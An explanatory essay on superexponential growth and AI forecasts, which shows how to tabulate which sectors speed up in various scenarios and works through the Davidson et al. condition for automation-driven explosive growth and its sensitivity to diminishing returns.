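# Uneven superexponential growth: judging which sectors can follow AI's growth curve

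## What superexponential growth is and what it means for a sector to share it

Superexponential growth is growth whose rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. World population grew this way for most of the last two thousand years, and historical estimates suggest that the world economy did too. The term is now common in forecasts about artificial intelligence. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, which makes AI an obvious candidate for this kind of growth.

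In many of these forecasts, AI research, medicine and business accelerate together while schools, courts, housing and care change little. This unevenness may be right, since some sectors have good reasons to lag. But it can also appear because the writer sped up the sectors that seemed interesting and forgot the rest. Telling the two cases apart requires a few definitions.

### The growth curves

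Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as when a bricklayer lays 500 bricks a day. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so savings at 3% interest double about every 23 years, however large they get. Under superexponential growth, the percentage goes up. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives the example of the world economy, which doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

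Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Not every superexponential curve has one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, mentions double exponentials, which keep accelerating but never reach infinity. Suppose each doubling takes 4 months divided by its number in the sequence, so the first takes 4 months, the second 2, the third 4/3 and the fourth 1. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the curve stays finite at every date. Even so, it would have doubled more than 12,000 times by month 40.

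One equation covers most of these cases:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here S is the size of whatever grows, such as the level of technology in a field, and dS/dt is how fast S rises. The exponent contains β, which measures the diminishing returns to research, or how sharply new ideas become harder to find as the field advances. In this simplified version, β is a net figure equal to the rising difficulty of finding ideas minus any help past progress gives to the next step.

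Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β), and the sign of β determines how that rate changes as S grows. When β is 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, so growth is exponential. When β is positive, the growth rate falls as S rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last, and at β = 1 growth is linear. When β is negative, the growth rate rises with S, and in the equation S reaches infinity at a finite time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that this happens when feedback loops overcome diminishing returns.

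The equation implies that each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before, which is twice as long at β = 1 and half as long at β = −1. Roodman's fit to world output since 10,000 BCE corresponds to β = −0.55, so each doubling takes about 32% less time than the last.

Hyperbolic growth is also called "explosive growth", but that phrase can describe exponential growth too. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses it for growth of 30% a year or more, about ten times the rate of today's rich economies. An economy that grew by a steady 30% a year would meet that definition, doubling every two years and eight months, but its growth would be exponential.

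### Forty months to infinity

Suppose a quantity first doubles in 4 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (β is then about −0.15). The doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. These times add up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the quantity would double infinitely many times within that period.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Size (start = 1) | Size at that date if every doubling took 4 months | Length of the next doubling |
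|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.1 | 1,024 | 91 | 6 weeks |
| 20 | 35.1 | 1 million | 441 | 15 days |
| 30 | 38.3 | 1 billion | 763 | 5 days |
| 50 | 39.8 | 1 quadrillion | 988 | 15 hours |

No real quantity can follow the table to its end. Each doubling requires steps such as running an experiment or building a machine, and eventually those steps take longer than the time allowed. Roodman makes the same point about innovations, which take time to adopt, and says that time lags rule out infinities. Resources also run short. Epoch AI estimates that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before reaching its limits. That is only about ten doublings, so a quantity that needed energy in proportion to its size would reach the limit in month 26. Better efficiency would allow more doublings, but not an unlimited number.

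If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, without end, the quantity would become infinite at month 40. That is impossible, so the pattern must break before then, but the arithmetic doesn't determine when. The quantity will have risen eightfold if growth slows after the third doubling and a billionfold if it slows after the thirtieth. Nearly all disputes about AI and growth concern outcomes between those two.

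Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the 10% rule to model superexponential growth in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, and gave such growth a probability of 40 to 45%. Their median starting point was a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. From there, the rule alone would produce infinitely many doublings by the end of 2028.

They projected the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. This number can become infinite without any physical quantity doing so. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents the successor to that forecast, explains that the trend would go to infinity if a system beat people at tasks of every length. The time horizon could then no longer register further improvement. In the same model, AI's later self-improvement levels off at the limits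 of intelligence. Judging whether a growth curve is plausible therefore requires checking what its vertical axis measures.

The curves are also hard to tell apart early on. In the example, the second doubling takes 3.6 months instead of 4, a gap that measurement error can easily hide. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons on METR's original set of tasks doubled every 196 days over the whole record and every 165 days since 2023. The drop may be the start of a superexponential curve or a shift from one exponential to a steeper one. It could also be noise, since 165 days is within the error range of the 196-day estimate. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares straight-line, accelerating and levelling-off models of the same kind of data, and finds that the choice among them depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

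### A doomsday that came due

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and it predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. The actual population on that day was a little over 8 billion.

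The curve's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. But Bradshaw et al. (2026) estimate that the underlying feedback loop, in which more people led to faster growth, broke down in the 1950s, before von Foerster published. They report that the growth rate has declined since 1962. A total can stay close to a curve for decades after the cause of its acceleration has gone, so the growth rate gives earlier warning than the level.

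Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. The public had worried about food instead, and von Foerster's paper included a joke about people being squeezed to death. Limits that come from what people want matter a good deal for schools, courts and care.

Roodman ran a more careful version of the exercise on economic output, with random shocks built in, and got a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. He takes this only to indicate a direction, in which output could become very large or the system could break down. He also reports that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts from earlier history. The fit is poor evidence for any date but better evidence that acceleration is an ordinary possibility, because standard growth models produce it once reinvested output improves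 technology as well as building factories.

### Capability, discovery, output and share of GDP

"Medicine takes off" could mean several things, and scenarios often switch between them. AI capability is what a system can do, such as the tasks it finishes and the tests it passes. The pace of discovery in a field is how fast it produces results that hold up, such as proofs, materials or drug candidates. A sector's output is the quantity of goods and services that reaches users, such as patients treated or flats built. Its share of GDP is the fraction of the economy's total income it earns, which depends on both prices and quantities.

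Capability can run ahead of discovery. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example in its abstract, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Discovery can also run ahead of output, since a drug candidate treats nobody until somebody has tested, manufactured and prescribed it.

Output and share of GDP can even move in opposite directions, most clearly in computing. Jones (2026) points out in the lecture *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a phone today holds about 100 million times more transistors than a comparable device could have held in the early 1970s. Yet the share of US GDP that goes to computing peaked at just under 4.5% around 2000 and has since fallen to about 3%, because prices fell faster than quantities rose. As a hypothetical example, if buyers take ten times as much computing at a twentieth of the price,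 they spend half as much on it. Judging the computer industry by its share of GDP would therefore wrongly suggest that it has been shrinking for a quarter of a century.

Keeping these apart also shows where the experts disagree. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's essay, stresses that Jones accepts very rapid gains in capability, past and future, but still expects only a modest addition to economic growth in the medium term. Epoch AI gives about even odds that AI will drive economic growth of 30% a year or more at some time this century. Both could accept the same chart of AI capability, but they disagree about how much of that capability translates into output.

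### Bottlenecks, substitution and the Baumol effect

A bottleneck is a slow input or step that limits the output of a whole process. If a building site has a hundred bricklayers and one crane, the crane limits how fast the building goes up, and hiring more bricklayers barely speeds up the work.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is very high for two brands of petrol but close to zero for a surgeon and an anaesthetist, because a second anaesthetist cannot do the surgeon's work. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the tasks weak links.

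Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) bases its account of AI and growth on such links. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output stays constrained even when rapidly improving machines do most of the tasks. The tightness of the constraint depends on σ and on the slow tasks' share of total spending.

The Baumol effect is the tendency of slowly improving sectors to take a growing share of spending as everything else becomes cheaper. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so haircuts become expensive compared with computers. Lecture slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) give an extreme example, a model in which machines take over nearly all tasks but workers still earn two thirds of GDP because the few tasks left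 to them are scarce and essential.

The same mechanism thus lowers computing's share of the economy and raises the share of slow sectors. If care or teaching takes up more and more of the economy in a scenario, that doesn't show progress in those sectors, and may mean they are improving more slowly than the rest.

### Going faster and sharing the curve

A sector can speed up a great deal without sharing AI's growth curve. The useful measure is the pace multiplier, which is how many times faster a sector advances than at a stated earlier rate. A sector whose results used to double every ten years and now double every two has a pace multiplier of 5. If the multiplier stays at 5, the sector is growing exponentially again, but at a faster rate. To share a superexponential curve, its multiplier has to keep rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

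A sector can share superexponential growth in two ways. Its progress may speed up its own further progress, as better AI does in AI research. Or it may draw on another field that is accelerating, provided that no step in between runs at a fixed speed. That condition is hard to meet. If a project takes four months of design and four of construction, and AI keeps cutting only the design time, the work speeds up at first, and a chart of the early years would look like the start of explosive growth. But the project can never go more than twice as fast as it originally did, even if design takes no time at all.

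The answer may also differ between discovery and output within a single sector, so we need to ask about both. If one sector speeds up, what would have to be true for another to follow?

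## Listing what a scenario speeds up, what it leaves alone and why

Whether one sector would follow another depends on the scenario's claims about each, and few authors list these claims in one place. A scenario may give the pace of AI research in the main text, discuss robots in a supplement and leave out schools. The first step is therefore to make a table with a row for every sector and fill it in from the text.

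It is best to list the sectors before reading the scenario, because a list copied from the text can't show which sectors the text leaves out. A workable list is AI research, other science, medicine, energy, construction, robots, office work, schools, courts and care.

### Four entries for each sector

Each row needs the quantity that grows, its pace multiplier, the date when the speed-up starts and the author's reason.

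Readers can easily mistake which quantity a scenario speeds up. AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI speeds up its own research. Early in 2026, the company makes progress 50% faster than it would without AI, and by January 2027 it goes three times as fast. These figures cover only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast makes AI as a whole improve only 1.25 times as fast, and tripling it makes AI improve twice as fast.

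The entry for the multiplier includes the earlier rate it refers to and, where the text allows, its value at two dates, because you can't tell from one value whether the multiplier keeps rising.

Some forecasts count from an event instead of a calendar date. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies, and he thought they could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Slow progress in medicine before they arrive is therefore not evidence against his prediction. *AI 2027* dates events by month, but says the developments it places in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster, so a year of the story could take anywhere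 from ten weeks to five years.

### Argued, assumed or missing

The fourth entry, the reason, takes the most judgment, especially for sectors that stay slow, because an author may argue that a constraint exists, assume one or never mention the sector.

To argue for a constraint, an author has to name something that takes time and explain why AI can't shorten it. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia, for instance, has to run for years because the disease takes years to appear. A reader can check that claim, which would be wrong if, say, a blood test revealed the disease much earlier. An author who assumes a constraint only states the result, such as "hospitals change slowly". That may well be true, but it gives the reader nothing to check and no idea when it would stop being true.

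When a scenario doesn't mention a sector, readers tend to assume the sector will stay as it is. That is a strong forecast, and an author who left the sector out hasn't argued for it. Suppose a scenario never mentions schools, but AI makes families five times richer by 2035. For schools to stay the same, those families would have to want the same class sizes and school day as before, and nobody could be offering them anything better.

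Changes in one sector also affect sectors that the scenario leaves alone. Amodei points out that success in biology alone would transform the American debate about how to pay for pensions and health care for the old. In Transformation Economy, one of five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI gives everyone expert help with legal drafting, and the extra demand overwhelms institutions. If a court keeps the same staff and procedures while people file three times as many claims, people wait longer for a decision and the public gets a worse service.

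A blank should therefore go into the table as "unknown". Anyone who needs a number there, for example to calculate growth for the whole economy, has to supply it and label it as their own.

### Where the authors argue for the slow parts

Amodei's method is to ask how much more intelligence would help with a given task. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from extra pilots, in his example, and extra intelligence can be just as useless when something else is scarce. He names five things that can get in the way:

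- The speed of the outside world. Cells divide and people answer messages at their own pace. Where each experiment depends on the result of the last, the waiting times add up.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them, and it isn't clear that far cleverer physicists would do much better.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that a vast increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
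- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments hold back even inventions that work. His examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators.
- Physical laws. A square centimetre of chip can hold only so many transistors before they become unreliable.

Only the physical laws are absolute. Amodei expects AI to find ways around much of the rest over time, for example by using cell cultures to learn what now requires experiments on live animals. So the table should also record how long each constraint is supposed to last.

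His confidence varies a good deal by sector. He worries most about data and waiting times in biology, but still estimates a speed-up of at least tenfold there. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, since too many experiments would have to work first time. He is less sure about economic growth, because people and their institutions get in the way, and he calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario". He suggests that AI could help judges be more impartial, but he gives no rate and calls his ideas about government somewhat vague.

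In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from people instead of tasks. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. If everything sped up equally, they note, the same events would happen sooner. But human thinking and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules, so they call the change "asymmetric acceleration". Because speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing people down, they also describe a version in which technology keeps its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

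One example is the FDA, the American drug regulator. Its advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much change as 150 days do now.

A scenario has better grounds for holding human thinking speed fixed than for holding institutional schedules fixed. No government can make its citizens think ten times as fast, but a legislature can quickly shorten a notice period if it wants to. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend reforming slow institutions before the acceleration starts. A scenario in which a fixed timetable keeps an institution slow therefore needs to explain why nobody changes the timetable.

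MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a roughly tenfold speed-up, but for technology as a whole. They expect progress to accelerate more than average in mathematics and computer science and less in drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Amodei's tenfold figure is for biology and medicine together. Two rows with the same number can therefore reflect opposite views about whether medicine is a fast sector or a slow one.

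A third argument for slow sectors comes from Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed the scenario on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). He expects society to speed up because people will have fast AI advisers to talk to, but by less than AI does because people will still think at their usual speed. He therefore rejects the naive calculation that if AIs think a hundred times as fast as people, society will make centuries of progress in a year. His argument is sensible, but it leaves the multiplier for social change anywhere between 1 and 100.

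### Where the authors chose the speed

Scenario writers add some constraints deliberately. The Government Office for Science wrote its five scenarios so that civil servants could test policies against them. It picked six uncertainties, including AI capability and adoption, and scored each from 1 to 5 in every scenario. In Slow Burn, adoption gets a 1, and public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care, education and criminal justice. In Augmented Growth, adoption gets a 4, and AI transforms public services. This contrast follows from the scores the Office chose, so it isn't evidence about how fast hospitals or schools would adopt AI. The Office presents the scenarios as tools rather than predictions and gives no probabilities.

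The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, and this choice has a larger effect on the slow sectors. It was made because a policy test needs a future without the policy in it. But the British state runs the courts and most hospitals and schools, so leaving out policy holds fixed much of what sets the pace in those sectors. Their slowness in the scenarios is therefore not a finding.

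Plan A limits growth by treaty. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to cap it at one doubling a year. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, adds in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario's growth is still fast. According to a footnote, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out at about 70% a year, and would grow more without the limits on AI and robots.

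Once growth reaches the cap, though, it is only exponential, so Plan A can't show whether an economy without a treaty would keep accelerating.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the same decade, or about 3% a year. The Government Office for Science is writing mainly about Britain and the AI Futures Project about the world, but that hardly explains the difference between a third and 200-fold. Plan A has more capable AI and huge numbers of robots, while in Augmented Growth people stay involved in most tasks and robots aren't widespread outside industry. The growth figures follow from these assumptions, so a reader has to test them to judge which scenario is more plausible.

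### What the authors leave out

Amodei covers five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He says he is setting aside robotics, manufacturing and energy. He reasonably picked the areas with the most potential to improve human life directly, but that doesn't imply they would move fastest. He mentions schools and housing only in passing and doesn't explain why.

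In a footnote on AI research, Amodei accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects the effect on other fields to be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit them. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that this feedback loop has already started and is substantially speeding up Anthropic's work. The two statements are compatible, and together they give AI research a rising multiplier while leaving biology's at about ten.

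AI 2027 follows AI research almost month by month, then turns to robots, which multiply in special economic zones free of the usual red tape. The story centres on an AI company and two rival governments, so other sectors come in mostly where they affect the AI race. The American defence department is one of the few institutions whose slowness the scenario explains, by its bureaucracy and purchasing rules. Schools and care have no storyline of their own, and the scenario doesn't list what it leaves out.

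Plan A is broader. Kokotajlo describes robots building new apartments and only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37, though he admits that the social effects are hard to predict. In Alexander's summary, various diseases get cured, including cancer in 2035, but he gives no multiplier for how much medical progress speeds up.

The Government Office for Science is the most explicit about its gaps. It warns that its six uncertainties don't focus on social effects, and that shortages of energy and computing power could constrain AI in many futures. It asks each department to work out what a scenario would mean for its own area, which leaves the blank rows for departments to fill in.

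The table below gives the main entries. "Argued" and "assumed" refer to the author's reason for the pace, whether fast or slow.

| Scenario | What grows | Pace multiplier | Start | Reason for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Major discoveries in biology | At least 10 | When powerful AI arrives | Argued: more talent helps, but experiments take time |
| Amodei | Progress in neuroscience | About 10 | Same | Argued: same kinds of tools as biology |
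| Amodei | GDP of poor countries | None; 20% growth a year as a "dream" | Same | Argued: people and institutions slow it down |
| Amodei | Schools, housing | Unknown | – | Only passing mentions |
| AI 2027 | Better AI algorithms | 1.5, rising to 3 | Early 2026 to January 2027 | Argued: AI does more of the research |
| AI 2027 | Robots | Not a single figure | After AI overtakes people | Assumed: governments lift the usual rules |
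| AI 2027 | Schools, care | Unknown | – | No storyline |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology as a whole | 10 or more | When AI can replace human researchers | Argued: AI labour grows far faster than human labour |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Human decisions | Close to 1 | Same | Argued: brains and schedules keep their speed |
| Plan A | World GDP | About 15, compared with 2000–2019 | 2030s | Assumed: a treaty caps growth |
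| Plan A | Social change | Between 1 and 100 | Mid-2030s | Argued: slow people with fast advisers |
| UK, Slow Burn | Use of AI in health, education and criminal justice | None given | By 2030 | Assumed: low score for adoption |
| UK, Augmented Growth | GDP | None; up to a third in a decade | 2030s | Assumed: people stay involved in most tasks |

The texts by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse are standard references for explosive progress, but both could be right without medicine sharing AI's growth curve, because a steady tenfold speed-up isn't superexponential. The speed-up clearly increases over time in AI research, and in Plan A it increases across the whole economy until the treaty stops the increase.

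### Errors to look for

The most common mistake is to apply one multiplier to every field. The Government Office for Science comes close to this in its summary of Take-Off, its fastest scenario, where decades of breakthroughs arrive within years and bring transformative benefits "across all fields". Amodei's tenfold figure for neuroscience is more defensible. He carries it over from biology, arguing that both fields advance through a few new tools for measuring and intervening. That argument works for brain implants and gene editing but less well for behavioural therapy, which he also expects AI to improve, because a new therapy takes as long to test as patients take to recover. A forecaster copying a multiplier from one field to another should first check that whatever limited it in the first field is equally strong in the second.

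Another mistake is to read a benchmark trend as an output trend. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with about a 50% success rate grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, but no software company shipped 180 times as many products. The Office warns that the measure doesn't determine how fast anyone adopts AI, or how well AI does on messier work. Revenue trends can mislead in the same way. Kokotajlo remarks that Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in two years if one simply extended the trend, though he doesn't expect that to happen. He thinks automating the entire economy would be worth four times as much. A row about housing should be measured in homes completed and a row about medicine in patients treated, even where the only impressive figures are about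 AI.

Authors also exempt sectors because they find it hard to imagine them changing. In Augmented Growth, for example, construction has little exposure to AI and gains customers as other people's wages rise, while in Plan A robots are building apartment blocks by the mid-2030s. Plan A may be far too optimistic about robots, but the narrative of Augmented Growth doesn't explain why robots that can already adapt to changing conditions and work around people should remain uncommon outside industry. Plausible reasons include the robots' cost and the time it takes to build the factories that make them. An author who wants to keep construction slow should pick a reason and estimate how long it would hold construction back.

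## Testing whether a sector's progress speeds up its own next step

Many forecasters expect AI research to speed up its own progress and then progress in other fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote one version of this argument in their slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* According to this version, robots may take longer to develop, and doctors and lawyers may be slow to use AI, but automating AI research is still enough for a growth explosion because millions of automated researchers will then solve the remaining problems.

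In the paper that followed, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and colleagues work out how much automation would be enough. Their answer is a sum of four terms, simple enough to check with a calculator.

### How the loop builds up

Start with a single research field in which people do all the work. Its technology S improves at this rate:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

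R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Here β measures only how much harder ideas become to find, whereas the simpler equation at the start used a net figure. To keep growth steady, research effort has to grow β times as fast as the technology. At a β of 3.1, a field needs 3.1% more research each year to keep improving by 1% a year.

Progress in one field can also speed up progress in another. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Suppose a 10% improvement in chips leads to 20% better software, but a 10% improvement in software leads to only 4% better chips. The original 10% improvement in chips then leads to a further 8%, and the next round brings 6.4%, so the boost dies out. If the 4% were 6%, the original 10% would lead to a further 12%, and each round would be larger than the last. A strong effect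 in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but if either effect is zero, there is no loop.

Better technology also raises output, and higher output pays for more research. As long as people do the research, this loop is weak, because doubling GDP doesn't double the number of people. For most of history, extra output did lead to more people, which helps explain why world population grew hyperbolically for so long. Rich countries today can hire a larger fraction of their population as researchers, but only up to a point.

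Automation removes that limit. If computers do the research, an economy with twice the GDP can buy twice as many of them, and better chips and software make each one do more. Progress and output feed back into research more strongly as machines take over more of the work.

### The condition for explosive growth

According to Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes superexponential when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

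The symbols mean the following:

- f_Y is the automated share of the work in producing goods and services.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the automated shares of research on software, on computer hardware and on all other technology.
- β_S, β_H and β_A are the diminishing returns in those three kinds of research.
- α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings and machines, so 1−α is labour's share.

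The terms add up because each gives the further percentage rise in effective computing power that an initial 1% rise eventually causes through one channel. Effective computing power is the number of chips times their quality times the efficiency of the software. If machines do a fifth of software research, the 1% rise increases research effort by 0.2%, and software eventually improves by 0.2% divided by β_S. Automated production raises output, which pays for more chips. Other technology also raises output, and labour's share appears in that term because firms reinvest part of the extra output in buildings and machines, which raises output again.

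The sum works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the loop amplifies any outside push but can't keep accelerating by itself.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy as a whole, with a labour share near 0.6. One percentage point of automation therefore counts five times as much in hardware research as in software research or production. In other research it counts about half as much, since 1 ÷ (0.6 × 3.1) is 0.54. The four weights of 1, 1, 5 and 0.54 add up to 7.54, which gives these thresholds:

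- 13% automation, if it is the same everywhere (1 ÷ 7.54)
- 17%, if it happens only in software and hardware research (1 ÷ 6)
- 20%, if it happens only in hardware research (1 ÷ 5)

Software research alone reaches exactly 1 when machines do all of it, and other research alone never exceeds 0.54. This fits what Trammell and Korinek found when they reviewed growth models with full automation: automating all production would raise growth dramatically even on its own, while automating research might not.

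In the main simulation, machines do all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. The sum is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or 1.33, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

A sum above 1 can still mean slow acceleration. For software research alone, fully automated and running on a fixed stock of chips, a β of 0.99 means each doubling takes 0.7% less time than the last, and the singularity arrives after about 145 times the length of the first doubling. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 13% less time, and the wait is less than eight times the length of the first doubling. An economy slightly past 13% automation might therefore look ordinary for decades.

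This form of the condition also assumes that plentiful machine work can partly replace scarce human work. Weak links make the condition harder to meet, but Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads fast enough.

### Where the estimates of β come from

The values of β for chips and for the whole economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, research productivity falls by about 7% a year while the number of transistors on a chip grows by 35%, so β is about 0.2. For the American economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year while technology improves by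 1.5%, so β is above 3.

Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any technology for which Bloom and colleagues report a clearly positive β. Even so, doubling the number of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a figure people often cite as proof that ideas are running out. Companies kept hiring more researchers, which advanced the technology so far that research productivity fell quickly despite the mild diminishing returns.

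Crops are much harder to improve. β is estimated at 4.5 to 7.2 for corn, 3.8 to 6.3 for soybeans and 3.7 to 6.8 for wheat, depending on which research spending counts. To keep yields growing, the number of researchers had to rise almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, according to Chicago Booth. Cotton has a β of 2.5 on one measure and −0.9 on the other, and the negative estimate suggests it may have become easier to improve over time. Because the choice of spending data can change the sign of β, the estimate for any single crop deserves limited weight.

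Bloom and colleagues (2019) give no β for medicine, because they measure its progress in years of life saved, which is not a percentage growth rate. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over one in 2006. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, they also count new drugs approved per researcher. That number was 11 times lower in 2007 than in 1970, but had recovered to 5 times lower by 2014. A field can get easier before it gets harder, or recover after a long decline, and a single β would not show either change.

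Some people dispute that such declines show ideas getting harder to find. According to an essay published by the OECD, American corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year from 1980 to 2008, with roughly constant research. One could say that nothing became harder, since the same effort brought the same gain. But the percentage growth rate is the right measure for judging superexponential growth, because steady gains in bushels are linear growth. That rate fell from 1.5% to 1% as yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to 150.

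Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to all American firms and found that patents per research dollar had risen since the 1970s, with similar increases for highly cited patents and breakthroughs. Firms with more new patents still became more productive, but other factors held growth down after 2002. As Fort and colleagues acknowledge, patents cover only some ideas. The most valuable ones might be unpatented.

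If they are right, the β of 3.1 partly reflects obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation or weak competition. That would matter a good deal for a single sector, where AI might find ideas quickly without removing the obstacles. It hardly affects the threshold, which falls only from 13% to about 12% if β for the whole economy is halved to 1.55.

### Rerunning the condition with a higher β for software

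The software figure is the least certain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the returns to research, λ/β, in several kinds of software. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the useful effort, because they get in each other's way. If λ is 1, the returns are 1/β, the weight on software in the condition.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a typical value of 1.25 from this work, equivalent to a β of 0.8, but allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in its setting for diminishing returns. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate about 0.83, or a β of 1.2. In the software-only loop, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if β is 0.8, and 15% more if it is 1.2. Existing data isn't enough to tell which value is closer for AI.

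One difficulty is deciding what to count as research effort. A count of people who write chess programs grows much faster than a count of everyone working on game-playing software, because it starts from a lower base. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. That assumption is implausible, so the result mostly reflects how poor the data are.

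Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and the supply has grown enormously along with the number of researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, gives computing power about two thirds of the weight in AI research and thinking one third. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software expands only the thinking, so the returns fall by about two thirds, to below 1. The paper proposes testing this with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

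The next table reruns the main simulation's mix, with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. The other values stay the same.

| β for software | Basis | Sum | Automation needed elsewhere to exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Typical estimate across kinds of software | 1.6 | None |
| 1 | Value in the main simulation | 1.3 | Anything above 0% |
| 1.2 | Chess | 1.2 | 3% |
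| 2.4 | Typical estimate with the returns cut threefold | 0.7 | 9% |
| 3.1 | Software as hard to improve as the whole economy | 0.6 | 10% |

At a β of 2.4 the explosion doesn't happen. A 1% rise in computing power brings another 0.74%, then 0.55% and so on, for a total of just under 4%, including the first 1%. That would be a large speed-up, but growth wouldn't keep accelerating.

This row is somewhat too pessimistic, because a higher β only roughly represents a shortage of experiments. Better chips and higher output would also increase the computing power available for experiments. Allowing for that brings the 9% down to about 5%, which puts the main simulation almost exactly on the line.

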